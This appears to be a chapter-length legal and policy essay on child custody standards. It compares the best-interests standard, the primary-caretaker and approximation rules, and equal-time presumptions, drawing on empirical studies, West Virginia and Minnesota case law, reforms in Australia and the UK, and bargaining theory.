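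In *Benevolent Sexism in Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021) gave 355 judges in the United States and Canada a one-page case. The parents of a six-year-old girl and a four-year-old boy had divorced two years earlier. The parent with primary custody, a geologist who had stayed at home with the children, had received a lucrative job offer in a city about 200 miles away and wanted to take them along. The other parent, who worked for a large law firm and had the children three weekends out of four, objected. About half the judges read that the mother wanted to move, and the rest that the father did. Within each country, the two versions were otherwise the same.

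| Judges | Granted the mother's request | Granted the father's request |
|---|---|---|
| **All judges** | 56% of 170 | 42% of 185 |
| **Mostly generalists (Denver and Canada)** | 70% of 116 | 48% of 132 |
| **Family-court specialists (Austin and New York)** | 30% of 54 | 26% of 53 |

The 14-point difference among all the judges is good evidence of bias, because chance would not easily produce a difference that large and the two versions differed only in the parents' sex. The specialists showed almost no difference, but a sample of 107 could easily miss a moderate one.

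The same figures show a lot of noise. The judges who read about the mother split 96 to 74, so two of them picked at random would disagree about 49% of the time, roughly as often as two coin tosses differ. Some of this disagreement probably reflects local practice, since the judges came from many places. The 63 family-court judges from New York agreed more. Of these, 52 refused the move, so two of them would disagree only about 29% of the time. This fits Schneider's claim that shared training and customs restrain judges. But specialists at the Austin conference, who came from all over the country, granted the request 43% of the time.

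Supporters of discretion could fairly object that one page leaves out the information a hearing provides. The case also concerned a move after an earlier custody order, and judges may think differently about a first award. Records of real cases avoid the first problem but have others. Rachlinski and Wistrich mention a study of 108 relocation cases in British Columbia, where courts allowed 59% of mothers and 38% of fathers to move. Mothers made 93% of the requests, so the figure for fathers is based on about eight men.

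The psychologist Andrea Miller gave judges and laypeople a case much closer to that of A and B, in which two equally qualified parents with full-time jobs both wanted primary custody of their two children. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, only 3% of the judges gave the father more time than the mother. Judges and laypeople who supported traditional gender roles favored the mother, and the judges did so more strongly. *Judicial Gender Bias Has Its Benefits* (2018), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, gives the sample as 500 state judges and 500 laypeople. It objects that the legal test is the child's welfare, not the parents' qualifications. A judge might sincerely believe that children do better with their mothers, but if she assumes this about every family, she is applying the old maternal preference and has learned nothing from the hearing.

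Miller's results also cast doubt on the idea that specialists are less biased. The University of Illinois' *Study*, a news release about her research, reports that judges with more expertise in family law tended to be more biased, whereas the specialists in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment barely favored either sex. The two experiments used different tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. *Judging the Best Interests of the Child* examines why judges working under an explicitly gender-neutral statute gave different accounts of the "tender years" preference for mothers.

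### Why the standard survives

Scott and Emery believe that the best-interests standard has lasted for decades, despite its many faults, largely because powerful groups oppose every precise replacement. Women's groups have fought the equal-time presumption that fathers' groups want, and fathers' groups would fight just as hard against a rule that favors the main caretaker, who is usually the mother.

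In California, fathers' groups lobbied for a 1980 statute that some people read as a preference for joint custody. Women's groups had hardly taken part in that debate, but they began to organize in the mid-1980s, and in 1988 the legislature made clear that the law contained no such preference. In 2005 a coalition of fathers' groups sponsored a bill for a presumption of equal time. Women's groups, domestic-violence organizations, judges and the family-law section of the state bar opposed it, and it never got out of committee. In Minnesota, the courts adopted a preference for the primary caretaker in 1985. The legislature abolished it four years later, after opponents argued that it was unfair to fathers.

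Neither side objects strongly to a list of factors, because both can hope to win under it. Scott and Emery suspect that women's groups have not campaigned harder for a caretaker rule because mothers already do fairly well. In an Oregon survey, 70% of family lawyers agreed that judges were biased against fathers in custody cases, while only 5% saw a bias against mothers. Both sides have also won changes within the standard. Mothers' advocates secured the presumptions against violent parents, and fathers' advocates drew attention to alienation. Judges are content with the standard too, which Scott and Emery attribute partly to judges' misplaced faith in evaluators.

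This account is persuasive about legislatures but harder to test as an explanation of what judges think, since they might support the standard because they find they need it, as Schneider believes. Either way, the standard's long life is poor evidence that it works well, because the political deadlock would have protected a bad standard just as effectively.

### What discretion would have to achieve

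Elster, whose argument Schneider summarizes, asked whether better decisions are worth the harm that litigation does to children. If a rule automatically gave custody to mothers, children who would be better off with their mothers would lose nothing. Children who would do only slightly better with their fathers would benefit as well, because the difference would not justify a court battle. The rule would harm only children who would do enough better with their fathers to justify one, and Elster implied that there are few of them.

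Schneider replies that this exaggerates the harm done by litigation, since much of the conflict would exist without it. Elster also leaves out the possibility that a parent who has had a proper hearing will accept defeat more easily. And some wrong placements do serious harm, even endangering a child's life. This last point is important when one parent may be dangerous, but it matters little when both are fit.

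A calculation with invented numbers shows what a defender of discretion has to prove. Suppose that a rule sends 60% of children to the better home, and that judges who relied only on the evidence would get 75% right. In practice, however, personal leanings decide two cases in five, and these are right only half the time. The judges' success rate is then:

(0.6 × 75%) + (0.4 × 50%) = 65%

The judges still beat the rule by 5 percentage points. If living in the better home is worth 20 points to a child on the earlier scale of 0 to 100, the average gain is 0.05 × 20, or 1 point per child. Discretion would be worse for children overall if the extra conflict and delay harmed them by more than 1 point on average. If the judges relied only on the evidence, the gain would be 3 points.

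Nobody knows the true numbers, because nobody can establish which home was better. But researchers could test part of the defender's claim by showing some judges a one-page summary of a case and others the full hearing. If the judges who saw the hearing disagreed as much as those who read only the summary, it would be hard to believe the hearing was guiding them toward the better home. Closer agreement would not prove them right, since they might all share a bias.

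## Giving custody according to past caretaking

Some reformers would have the judge ask who has looked after the daughter of Parents A and B so far, rather than predict which home will be better for her over the next twelve years. The judge would then be asking about past events, such as who cooked her meals and who took her to the doctor, many of which other people saw. Scott and Emery accept that evidence about care also comes from inside a private household, but they think a judge can work out roughly how two working parents shared the care by hearing from teachers, doctors, babysitters and coworkers.

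Under both the primary-caretaker rule and the approximation rule, courts rely on a finding about past caretaking instead of a prediction about the child. They use that finding to choose a parent under the first rule and to divide the child's time under the second.

### Garska v. McCoy

*Michael Garska v. Gwendolyn McCoy* (1981), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia, is the leading case on the primary-caretaker rule. In 1978, fifteen-year-old Gwendolyn McCoy moved to North Carolina to live with her mother, who shared a trailer with Michael Garska. McCoy became pregnant by Garska the next month and returned to her grandparents in West Virginia before the birth. Her son had a chronic respiratory infection and needed hospital care. Her grandfather, a retired coal miner, learned that his union's medical insurance would cover the boy only if the grandparents adopted him, so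 McCoy signed a consent to the adoption. Until then Garska had sent one package of baby food and diapers. When he heard about the adoption, he visited his son for the first time, began sending $15 a week, and went to court for custody.

The trial judge gave Garska custody of the boy, finding that he was better educated and more intelligent than McCoy, could support the child better, spoke somewhat better English and had "a better appearance and demeanor". No evidence suggested that McCoy was an unfit mother.

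West Virginia's highest court reversed the decision. It had adopted a strong presumption in favor of mothers of young children in 1978, and the legislature had abolished all such preferences in 1980. Justice Richard Neely, who wrote the opinion, kept the structure of the old presumption but substituted "primary caretaker" for "mother". A trial judge now had to take three steps:

1. Decide which parent, before the trouble that led to the case, had taken primary responsibility for the child's care. Neely listed ten duties: meals; bathing and dressing; clothes; medical care; arranging time with friends; arranging babysitters or day care; bedtimes, nights and mornings; discipline; religious, cultural and social education; and teaching basic skills such as reading.
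2. Decide whether that parent met a minimum standard of fitness. A parent who failed to provide emotional support, routine cleanliness or nourishing food lost the benefit of the presumption. The judge was not to compare the two parents.
3. Give a fit primary caretaker custody.

If the parents had shared the care "in an entirely equal way", neither had the presumption, and the judge went back to comparing them. The rule also covered only children "of tender years", a term the court did not define exactly. West Virginia law already let children choose their own guardian at fourteen, and the judge could follow the wishes of a younger child who was mature enough to have an opinion.

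Parent A would win under this rule because A provided 70% of the care. The court would not consider B's income or better school.

### Trading custody for money

Neely doubted that judges could measure small differences between two fit parents, and thought they had no more reason to be ashamed of this than a physicist who cannot measure the speed of an electron. He wrote that the court would not have adopted an arbitrary rule if it had believed that full hearings placed children more intelligently. But he worried at least as much about the families who never reach a hearing.

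Suppose a court would order B to pay $1,000 a month if the girl lived with A, and A's lawyer puts A's chance of winning custody at 70%. B would be content with regular visits but threatens to ask for custody. A may well accept $700 a month to avoid a 30% risk of losing her. B would then save $300 a month by threatening to seek custody B did not want. Under the primary-caretaker rule, the lawyer could tell A that a fit parent with A's record can't lose, so A could ignore the threat.

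Neely called this the "Solomon syndrome". In the Bible, the true mother offers to give up her baby rather than let King Solomon cut him in half, and Solomon gives her the child. In a divorce, Neely argued, the parent who is more attached to the child accepts a worse bargain and gets no reward. That parent usually also has less money for a court case. He returned to the theme in a 1984 article subtitled "Child Custody and the Dynamics of Greed".

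The reasoning is sound, but Neely conceded in a footnote to his opinion that there was "very little hard evidence", and he relied on an interview with a court clerk in New Haven. Mnookin, whose work on divorce bargaining Neely had cited, later looked for the effect in his California study with Eleanor Maccoby. They found no evidence that fathers who used custody disputes strategically ended up paying less, at least where fairly precise guidelines set the amount of support. Neely had complained that West Virginia judges seldom examined the finances behind a settlement. Threatening a custody fight is probably more useful where support is negotiable. If so, a state could remove much of the problem by setting support with a formula, without changing its custody law.

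### Dividing the child's time

The primary-caretaker rule still produces a winner and a loser. Elizabeth Scott proposed the approximation rule in 1992 to avoid this. The American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and scholars that drafts recommended laws, adopted a version in 2000 and published it in 2002 in its Principles of the Law of Family Dissolution.

Under the rule Scott and Emery describe, the judge estimates how the parents shared the care of the child while they lived together and divides the child's time accordingly. In most cases both parents keep a say in important decisions. The judge hears no evidence about how good each parent is unless someone alleges that a parent is unfit. Scott and Emery would count serious domestic violence as unfitness but exclude claims of parental alienation, because nobody can evaluate those claims well enough.

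| A's share of past care | Primary-caretaker rule | Approximation rule |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | A has custody | 90% of the time with A |
| **70%** | A has custody | 70% of the time with A |
| **55%** | A has custody if the judge finds that A clearly did more; otherwise unclear | 55% of the time with A |
| **50%** | The judge compares the parents | Half the time with each |
| **30%** | B has custody | 30% of the time with A |

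Neely gave the presumption to a parent who was "clearly" the primary caretaker and withheld it where care was "entirely equal". A couple who split the work 55 to 45 fit neither description, so it is unclear whether the parent who did 55% would get the presumption.

Mistakes also have different effects under the two rules. If the judge wrongly puts A's share at 60% instead of 70%, A still wins custody under the primary-caretaker rule but loses about 36 days a year under approximation. If A did 54% and the judge puts it at 46%, the primary-caretaker rule could send the girl to live with the other parent, whereas approximation would move her there for about 29 more days a year. Approximation therefore does less damage in close cases and gives parents less reason to fight desperately over them. But it gives every couple something to argue about, because each percentage point adds about three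 and a half days a year.

Scott and Emery note that in many states a parent who has the child for at least 120 days a year counts as having joint custody when the court calculates child support. With a 30% share, B would have the child for about 110 days, so B might also have a financial reason to claim 33%. This is a smaller version of the problem that Neely wanted to eliminate.

### How West Virginia applied the rule

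For years, West Virginia's high court enforced its rule on trial judges who were reluctant to apply it. At least three times in the 1980s, it rejected a finding that the parents had shared the care equally.

The rule also protected fathers who were the primary caretakers. In *Timothy Fred Lewis v. Kathy F. Lewis* (1993), the mother had worked at a bank and then a pharmacy while the father, who was mostly unemployed, fed, bathed and dressed their daughter. A family law master, an official who hears such cases first, found that he was the primary caretaker. The trial judge gave the girl to her mother anyway, because he could not escape the conclusion that a small child, "especially a female child", belonged with her mother. The high court reversed the decision and told him to keep his personal convictions out of it.

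The judge changed his ruling, and the court upheld the father's custody in *Kathy F. Lewis v. Timothy F. Lewis* (1995). The case shows that a simple rule saves little time when a trial judge refuses to apply it. The facts were hardly in dispute, and the mother had admitted most of them, but her daughter, who was four when she filed for divorce, was eight before the courts finished.

By then the state's high court was itself weakening the rule. Chief Justice Workman, dissenting in *Patricia Ann S. v. James Daniel S.*, described a mother who had given up her job as a kindergarten teacher to raise three children at home. She planned most of the meals, did most of the laundry, volunteered at the school and took the children to the doctor. The father worked ten to twelve hours a day, traveled often on business, and helped in the evenings and on weekends. The lower courts found that neither parent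 was the primary caretaker, and a majority of the high court agreed. Workman thought her colleagues had valued a father's hours more highly than a mother's.

Once the presumption was gone, the case included everything the presumption was supposed to keep out. Three experts testified about which parent was better, one of them without having met the mother. According to Workman, the family law master also cut short the mother's testimony that her husband had beaten her. Workman's dissent is one-sided, as dissents are, but even the trial court wrote that the case looked like "a matter of competing experts". If a stay-at-home mother of three cannot count on being recognized as the primary caretaker, a lawyer cannot promise Parent A that a custody threat is empty.

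West Virginia replaced the primary-caretaker rule in 2000 with a statute based on the American Law Institute's approximation rule. The statute still based custody on past care but gave the secondary parent a share of the child's time. In 2022 the legislature replaced it with a presumption of equal time.

### Minnesota's experiment

Minnesota's supreme court adopted the rule in Pikula v. Pikula (1985) and predicted that it would largely end disputes over custody. Crippen (1990), a judge on the state's court of appeals, examined what happened next in *Stumbling Beyond Best Interests of the Child*. His court decided nine appeals over first awards of custody in 1984 and about thirty a year from 1986 to 1988.

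He also surveyed lawyers and judges. Of the 121 family lawyers who replied, 54% said the rule had avoided litigation only sometimes or rarely, and 51% said it frequently provoked competing claims. Among 133 trial judges, 75% thought it worked only sometimes, rarely or not at all, including 18% who thought it increased disputes.

Crippen concludes that the rule caused an "explosion of litigation". His evidence that it failed to reduce litigation is stronger than his evidence of an explosion. Before he asked the lawyers for their opinion, he told them in the questionnaire that custody litigation had been "unabated", and he admits that the wording was suggestive. A new rule also tends to produce appeals until courts have settled what it means. The number of divorce trials, many of which had nothing to do with custody, rose from 799 in 1984 to an average of 891 over the next four years, but had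 fallen to 815 by 1988.

Critics of caretaking rules had predicted that parents would fight about who did what, and many did. One lawyer told Crippen that judges became so focused on "counting diaper changes" that they lost sight of the children. Supporters could reply that diaper changes are at least real events, so a babysitter can contradict a parent who lies about them. That is an advantage over arguing about who loves the child more, but it did not make Minnesota's parents less bitter. Crippen asked the trial judges to rate how far disputes under the rule depended on claims of fault and virtue, from zero (not at all) to five (completely), and 70% answered three or higher.

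Crippen blames the way Minnesota's courts applied the rule more than the idea behind it. Judges disregarded past caretaking for any child over seven, even one who had expressed no preference. They sometimes gave the presumption to a parent who had taken over the care only a few months before the separation. The court of appeals upheld at least twelve findings that the parents had been equal caretakers, some of them in families where the mother had stayed at home. In *Maxfield v. Maxfield* (1990), a trial judge refused to apply the presumption partly because more than a year had passed between the separation and the trial, although, as Crippen points out, the same parent had cared for the children before and after the separation.

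Appeals courts seldom corrected findings about who the caretaker was. In more than a hundred appeals, they permanently reversed only eight decisions, and in seven of these the trial judge had not disputed who the primary caretaker was. This pattern began with Pikula, where the supreme court announced its rule but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which parent the rule favored. The judge observed that the care had been equal, although the mother had been the main supplier of the children's "food, clothing, bathing, and daily needs". The parents then agreed that she should have custody.

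Crippen had a stake in this explanation, since the supreme court had overruled his court for interfering too much with trial judges. But the contrast with West Virginia makes it plausible. The high court there enforced the rule more strictly, and Neely reported that the rule had greatly reduced litigation over children. He gave no figures, however, and he was praising a rule he had written. Minnesota's experience shows that a loosely enforced caretaking rule can fail to keep parents out of court, but nobody has comparable evidence that strict enforcement succeeds.

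Minnesota's legislature ended the experiment in 1989 by making past caretaking one factor among many. In Maxfield, the state's supreme court still called a young child's bond with the primary parent the "golden thread" of the analysis, so the legislature passed a second law in 1990 forbidding any presumption based on past caretaking.

### Whether care measures attachment

Parent A may have done all the laundry without being the person the daughter goes to after a nightmare. Some of Neely's ten duties bring a parent and child together, but a parent can do others, such as buying clothes, while the child is at school. In 1988 the family-law section of Minnesota's bar association told the state's supreme court that no empirical evidence showed that these duties alone produce a close bond.

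The choice of which duties to count affects approximation more than it affects the primary caretaker rule. Suppose A spends 28 hours a week on the girl's care and B spends 12, which gives A 70%. If 8 of A's hours go on laundry, cooking and phone calls while the girl is out, then counting only time spent with her leaves A with 20 hours to B's 12, or 62.5%. A is the primary caretaker on either count, but approximation needs a percentage, and no fact about the family determines which hours to count.

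Supporters reply that attachment is even harder to measure. Scott and Emery consider past care the best available sign of things a court cannot observe directly, including the bond between parent and child. This is reasonable if courts use past care only as a rough sign, but harder to defend if judges try to correct it by examining the relationship. In the first Lewis case, the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia warned judges not to identify the caretaker so mechanically that they ignored the emotional side of parenting. A judge who follows that advice has to assess the same private feelings that the rule was supposed to make irrelevant.

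The child's age matters too. Chambers (1984), in *Rethinking the Substantive Rules for Custody Disputes in Divorce*, supported a preference only for a parent who had given a preschool child a substantial majority of the daily care. A six-year-old is at the upper edge of that age group. Chambers saw no evidence that a fit father could not learn to look after an older child as well as a mother who had been doing it for years. He also thought the primary-caretaker rule exaggerated the importance of the child's bond with the primary caretaker compared with the bond with the other parent.

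Mnookin partly accepts the point about older children, but replies that a parent who has been doing the job has demonstrated the skills it requires, while the other would have much more to learn. That is a good reason to prefer A for the next month, but a weaker one for the next twelve years, because B could learn tasks such as packing a school lunch fairly quickly. This objection applies less to approximation, because B would have the girl 30% of the time and could go on learning.

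### Mothers, fathers and marriage

Both rules usually favor mothers, though neither mentions the sex of the parents. Mnookin cites figures showing that American mothers spent about 13.5 hours a week on child care in 2011 and fathers about 7.3. If a typical couple divided their child's time in the same proportions, the mother would have 65%. Mnookin grants that a realist might call approximation a maternal preference "in disguise". West Virginia's high court admitted in 1989 that its rule "inevitably involves some injustice to fathers" as a group.

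The father in the Lewis case won because he had done the caretaking. He would have lost under a maternal presumption, so the rules are more than the old preference under another name. Results under approximation also change as families do, and fathers have nearly tripled the time they spend with their children since 1965. Approximation treats fathers unequally only to the extent that couples have divided care unequally. Whether that is unfair depends on why they divided it that way. A father who never took an interest has little to complain about, but one who worked long hours because both parents wanted him to has a stronger complaint.

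A custody rule that parents know in advance might change how they behave while they are still together. Minnesota's supreme court hoped that the primary-caretaker rule might encourage parents to share the care. A father who knew that putting his child to bed would count might do it more often, which would be good for the child whatever his motives. But a parent planning to leave might try to keep the other from bathing the child, or rush to take over the child's care just before the separation. Some Minnesota courts rewarded such late changes, whatever the reason for them.

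Mnookin suggests that some feminists want mothers and fathers to share child care equally, and fear that a rule based on present habits will reinforce the idea that child care is a mother's job. He doubts that custody law has much effect in either direction, because he thinks law usually reflects the roles mothers and fathers already have and can do little to change them.

His support for approximation is therefore modest. He likes it as a transitional rule while the roles of mothers and fathers are changing, and he thinks it might make fathers less likely to use custody claims as bargaining chips. But he doesn't expect it to change where many children live, since most couples already divide custody much as they divided care before they separated. If he is right, the main benefit would have to come from shorter and less bitter disputes, and he offers no evidence of how large it would be.

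### Welfare or fairness

People who defend these rules often switch between two claims. One is that past care is an observable sign of the child's welfare, which courts cannot measure. The other is that past care is a fair basis for settling a dispute between two adults. Both claims support the same result for A and B, but they need different evidence.

Past care can serve as a proxy only if it predicts something about the child's future. Scott and Emery defend approximation mainly on this ground, arguing that it preserves arrangements and relationships the child already knows. They cite developmental research on the bond with the main caretaker and on the importance of fathers. Neely likewise thought that judges could predict love and willingness to sacrifice most intelligently from a parent's "track record". A good study could undermine this defense by finding that six-year-olds do equally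 well with either fit parent, because then nobody could say that the rule sends them to the better home.

West Virginia's high court gave a different welfare argument in 1989. It conceded that the primary caretaker would sometimes be the worse choice in the long run, but held that the rule was still best for children because custody litigation harms them so much. This argument is about the effects of the whole system, so a few bad placements do not refute it. But the argument depends on the rule reducing conflict, and Minnesota's experience is evidence that the rule may not.

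Giving custody according to past caretaking could still be fair despite all of these findings. *Divorce Child Custody Disputes*, a philosophical article, argues that a standard can settle such cases automatically without being arbitrary. Past care is a natural candidate because it gives the losing parent a reason that does not depend on the judge's own idea of a good childhood. The main caretaker may also have more to lose, which is why Chambers included the caretaker's interests in his case for the rule, though he put the child's first.

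It is hard to explain why caring for a child earns a parent a stronger claim to custody than earning the money to support the child. Suppose B worked nights so that the family could afford for A to stay home. Both made sacrifices under a plan they had agreed on, but only A's would count. B could fairly add that nobody had mentioned custody when they made the plan. A critic could also object that a child is not a prize for past service. This objection is decisive if one parent is likely to do the child serious harm, but the fitness condition already covers that case. It is much less persuasive when both parents are fit, because if a court cannot tell which home is better for the girl, being fair to the parents does not sacrifice any known interest of hers.

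Approximation may be fairer than the primary-caretaker rule, since B did 30% of the care and would lose custody altogether under that rule. If A and B had each done half of the care, a judge would still have to compare them under the primary-caretaker rule, while approximation would give each of them half of their daughter's time. Many fathers' groups want the law to start from equal time for every couple, however they shared the care before.

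## Equal time and agreement between the parents

Under an equal-time presumption, A and B would each have their daughter half the time, even though A did 70% of the care. The judge would not have to decide which of them is the better parent, or even how they had divided the care. A judge who accepts whatever A and B agree on does not have to rank them either. The two approaches are closely connected, because what A and B will agree to depends on what each expects a court to order if they don't.

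### The case for equal time

Parents with joint legal custody share major decisions, such as those about schooling and medical care. Parents with joint physical custody each have the child for a substantial part of the time, up to an equal split.

Supporters of equal time can use Mnookin's argument, although he rejects their conclusion. If nobody can show that the girl would be better off with A than with B, a judge has no obvious reason to give either parent more than half of her time.

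Some parents have gone further and claimed equal time as a constitutional right. *Does Parental Autonomy Require Equal Custody at Divorce?* (Brinig, 2005) describes some fifty lawsuits in which parents argued that a state may not reduce a fit parent's time with a child without proving harm. A Wisconsin parent who had 102 days a year made a similar argument for 182.5. Courts had by then rejected these claims. The Supreme Court developed the right to raise one's children mostly in disputes between parents and outsiders, such as a state that required all children to attend public schools. The right is much less help when two parents who both have it want the same time with their child.

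Another argument is that children need both parents. In *Rethinking Joint Custody* (1984), Scott and Derdeyn traced the popularity of joint custody partly to studies that linked continued contact with the father to better adjustment after divorce. Fathers complained that visits felt artificial, and some stopped visiting. Many mothers with sole custody felt overwhelmed. Joint custody seemed to offer something to everyone in the family.

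Equal time might also reduce the fighting. B would get half of the girl's time without having to prove that A is a bad parent, and would need good evidence to get more. Some advocates add that the hostility that judges see is often a temporary effect of the divorce, and that parents with equal power have less to fight over.

### The case against imposing it

Couples who get along can already choose equal time, so a judge applies the presumption only to couples who could not agree, and they are the least likely to manage it. A and B would have to choose one school, live close enough for the girl to reach it from both homes, and hand her over every few days for twelve years. Scott and Derdeyn found no empirical support for the assumption that parents will cooperate even if they did not choose the arrangement. Even advocates of joint custody once opposed ordering it against a parent's wishes.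 New York's highest court wrote in 1978 that imposing it on embittered parents "can only enhance familial chaos".

The danger is greater if one parent is violent, because every handover brings the victim and the abuser together. Evidence of violence can overcome the presumption, but victims have trouble proving abuse under any custody rule. A judge applying the best-interests standard can give some weight to serious remaining doubts about a parent, while an equal-time presumption resolves them in favor of equal time.

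A could also object that an equal split is not neutral. The girl would spend 73 fewer days a year with A than if the court followed the past division of care, and a parent who had done only 5% of the care would also get half. A legislature that adopts equal time has decided that past care should not count, which is as much a value judgment as deciding that it should.

### Equal-time laws in the United States

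In 1975 only North Carolina had a statute on joint custody. By 1984, according to Scott and Derdeyn, about thirty states did, and most of these laws at least implicitly let a judge order joint custody over a parent's objection. Brinig quotes later laws from Iowa and Maine that require a judge who refuses a parent's request for shared physical care to explain why it would not be best for the child.

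West Virginia went further by making equal time the default. Before 2022, under the West Virginia Code's *Allocation of Custodial Responsibility* (2021), courts tried to preserve the child's relationship with each parent who had done "a reasonable share of parenting functions". Since June 2022, under the Code's *Presumption in favor of equal (50-50) custodial allocation*, a parent who wants a different arrangement has had to prove that equal time is probably not in the child's best interest.

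If Mnookin is right about prediction, A will usually be unable to meet this burden of proof by showing that an unequal division would be better. Even if A succeeds, the judge has to draw up a schedule that "maximizes the time each parent has" and is consistent with the girl's welfare. The judge cannot maximize both parents' time, because giving A more days leaves fewer for B. The most natural reading is that the judge should stay close to an even split.

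The West Virginia Code's *Objectives; best interests of the child* (2026) lists stability, the continuity of existing attachments, and meaningful contact with both parents among the legislature's aims. Fairness between the parents is only a secondary objective. These aims conflict for A and B, since stability and continuity arguably favor keeping the 70–30 split.

Recording Law's *West Virginia Child Custody Laws* (2026) describes West Virginia as one of "a small group of states" with such a presumption. Kentucky enacted one in 2018, Arkansas in 2021, and Florida and Missouri in 2023. These laws all aimed to keep both parents substantially involved in the child's life after they separate.

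### Australia and the United Kingdom

While these states were adopting equal-time presumptions, Australia and the United Kingdom were moving away from weaker ones. After lobbying by fathers' groups, Australia adopted a presumption of "equal shared parental responsibility" in 2006. Mnookin points out that this resembled joint legal custody, because it concerned decisions about the child and did not require equal time. But a court that applied it also had to consider whether equal time would be practicable and in the child's interests.

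Mnookin summarizes research by Bruce Smyth and three colleagues on what happened next. In the most recent period they studied, judges ordered equal time in only 3% of litigated cases. The researchers thought this low figure appropriate because the cases judges have to decide usually involve deep and lasting conflict. Parents negotiated equal time in another 14% to 19% of litigated cases, but the researchers found no evidence that the new law had much effect on these settlements. Shared care was most common among cooperative, middle-class parents of elementary-school children.

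These findings are weak evidence about West Virginia's law, because Australian judges remained free to refuse equal time and usually did. They do suggest that judges with that choice seldom think equal time suits the families who need a ruling.

Australia's parliament repealed both the presumption and the duty to consider equal time through the Family Law Amendment Act 2023, which took effect in May 2024. Many parents had wrongly believed that the 2006 law entitled them to half of their child's time. Parliament meant the repeal to correct this belief and to focus decisions on each child's safety and needs.

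The presumption in England and Wales is weaker still. Since 2014, courts have had to presume that a parent's involvement will further the child's welfare unless there is evidence to the contrary. Parliament wanted to help children keep a relationship with both parents, but *Government proposes to repeal presumption of parental involvement from Children Act 1989*, in Local Government Lawyer, quotes a definition of involvement that excludes "any particular division of a child's time". An occasional letter could count as involvement. The presumption does not apply to a parent whose involvement would put the child at risk of harm.

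Critics nevertheless blamed the presumption for dangerous decisions. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner (2025), an official who speaks for victims, said it had helped abusers to inflict further harm through unsafe contact orders. To protect children better, the Ministry of Justice announced in a written statement to Parliament, *Family Justice* (2025), that it would repeal the presumption. A government review had found that unsupervised, face-to-face contact was the most likely result of an application to the family courts, even where there were allegations or findings of abuse. The review called the presumption one cause of this "pro-contact culture" but not the main one, so repeal alone may not change much.

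The repeal is part of the Courts and Tribunals Bill. The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026) reports that the bill reached its final stage in the House of Commons on October 13, 2026, after the Opposition belatedly proposed keeping the presumption. One Conservative member objected that repeal would "increase the state's power to erase one parent from a child's life". The bill then went to the House of Lords (UK Parliament, 2026). The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family justice to the public, expects no dramatic change in decisions, partly because courts have cited the presumption less often in recent years.

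### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

A custody law can affect a child even if her parents never see a judge. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argued that divorce law matters mainly as a background to private negotiation. Each parent knows roughly what a court would order and will not accept a deal that seems worse. The expected court result therefore gives each parent a set of bargaining chips, which Mnookin and Kornhauser called a bargaining endowment.

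They explained this with a childless couple who own $10,000 of stock and would each pay $1,000 to go to court. If a court would certainly divide the stock equally, each would end up with $4,000 after costs, so they would normally agree to take $5,000 each. The husband might threaten to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500, but she can ignore him, because suing would leave him with only $4,000. If the court would instead give all the stock to one of them, with even odds, a wife who dreads ending up with nothing might accept much less than $5,000 to avoid the gamble. Her husband could take advantage of this.

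Parents A and B can face the same kind of gamble. Mnookin and Kornhauser assumed that under the best-interests standard the winner would have the child for all but two weekends a month, which is about 87% of the time. If A and B are equally likely to win, each would have the child half the time on average, as under an equal-time rule.

But A is risk-averse, meaning that A would give up some time to avoid the chance of losing most of it. Suppose A rates different shares of the girl's time as follows:

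| Share of time with A | A's rating |
|---|---|
| **87%** | 100 |
| **50%** | 75 |
| **35%** | 50 |
| **13%** | 0 |

Going to court is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50 to A, which is no better than a guaranteed 35%. B is risk-neutral and values every day equally, so B will not accept less than the average of 50%. If they settle, A will have the girl for between 35% and 50% of the time. Because A fears losing, A could end up with as many as 55 fewer days a year than under an equal split.

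Other custody rules lead to different settlements. The figures below ignore legal costs and assume that A and B trade only time.

| Custody rule | What a court would order | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-interests standard** | 87% or 13% with A, at even odds | 35% to 50% |
| **Primary-caretaker rule** | 87% with A | 87% |
| **Approximation rule** | 70% with A | 70% |
| **Equal-time presumption** | 50% with A | 50% |

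A parent who did most of the care may have a better than even chance of winning in court. But even if A's chance were 70%, going to court would be worth 70 to A, less than the 75 A gives to a guaranteed half. A might therefore accept slightly less than half, despite having done 70% of the care.

Mnookin and Kornhauser called this effect "peculiarly ironic and tragic", because most people would expect a good parent to be unwilling to gamble with the relationship. A vague standard also favors the better negotiator and the parent who can more easily afford a long dispute. Both parents need lawyers just to find out how strong their positions are.

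Equal time would remove the penalty for being risk-averse, but so would any other rule with a predictable result. A does better under either caretaking rule than under equal time, as long as the court reliably recognizes A's share of the care, which courts in Minnesota often failed to do.

Parents can also trade time for money. Under the primary-caretaker rule, B would have to offer A something to get more than two weekends a month. Under equal time, A would have to get 73 days a year back from B to keep the old arrangement, perhaps by accepting less child support. A parent who never wanted half of the child's time could still ask for something in return for giving it up. Scott and Derdeyn worried that a legal preference for joint custody would also push reluctant parents into agreeing to it.

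This theory of bargaining is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Mnookin and Kornhauser admitted that no existing theory allowed confident predictions of how a change in the law would affect settlements. They apparently based their claim that fathers pretend to want custody on the same court clerk's interview that Neely used.

Their analysis of joint custody ended in a dilemma. It had advantages as a background to negotiation, because it was predictable and did not favor the bolder parent, but they thought it would "probably be disastrous" to impose it on parents who could not agree. How much this matters depends partly on how many custody cases judges have to decide. In Mnookin's California study, a judge decided only 14 of 933 cases and ordered joint custody in four of them. About 160 other couples had joint custody, nearly all through negotiation or mediation.

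The small number of court orders does not remove the danger, because a settlement reached under pressure can also leave a child between two hostile parents. Mnookin and Maccoby found that some of the California families with joint physical custody had been through substantial legal conflict. They thought it unwise for mediators or judges to encourage such parents to share custody.

### Letting the parents decide

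Mnookin and Kornhauser wanted the law to give parents much more authority over custody. Parents know their child better than a judge does, and they will have to carry out the arrangement. Agreement is cheaper and quicker than a trial and does less damage to the child's relationship with the parent who would have lost. Both parents and judges may make mistakes, and in most cases nobody can establish afterward whether either has.

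That last point is a good reply to anyone who assumes a judge would do better, but it does not show that parents choose well. Their responsibility for the child and the harm that a court battle does are stronger reasons for letting them decide.

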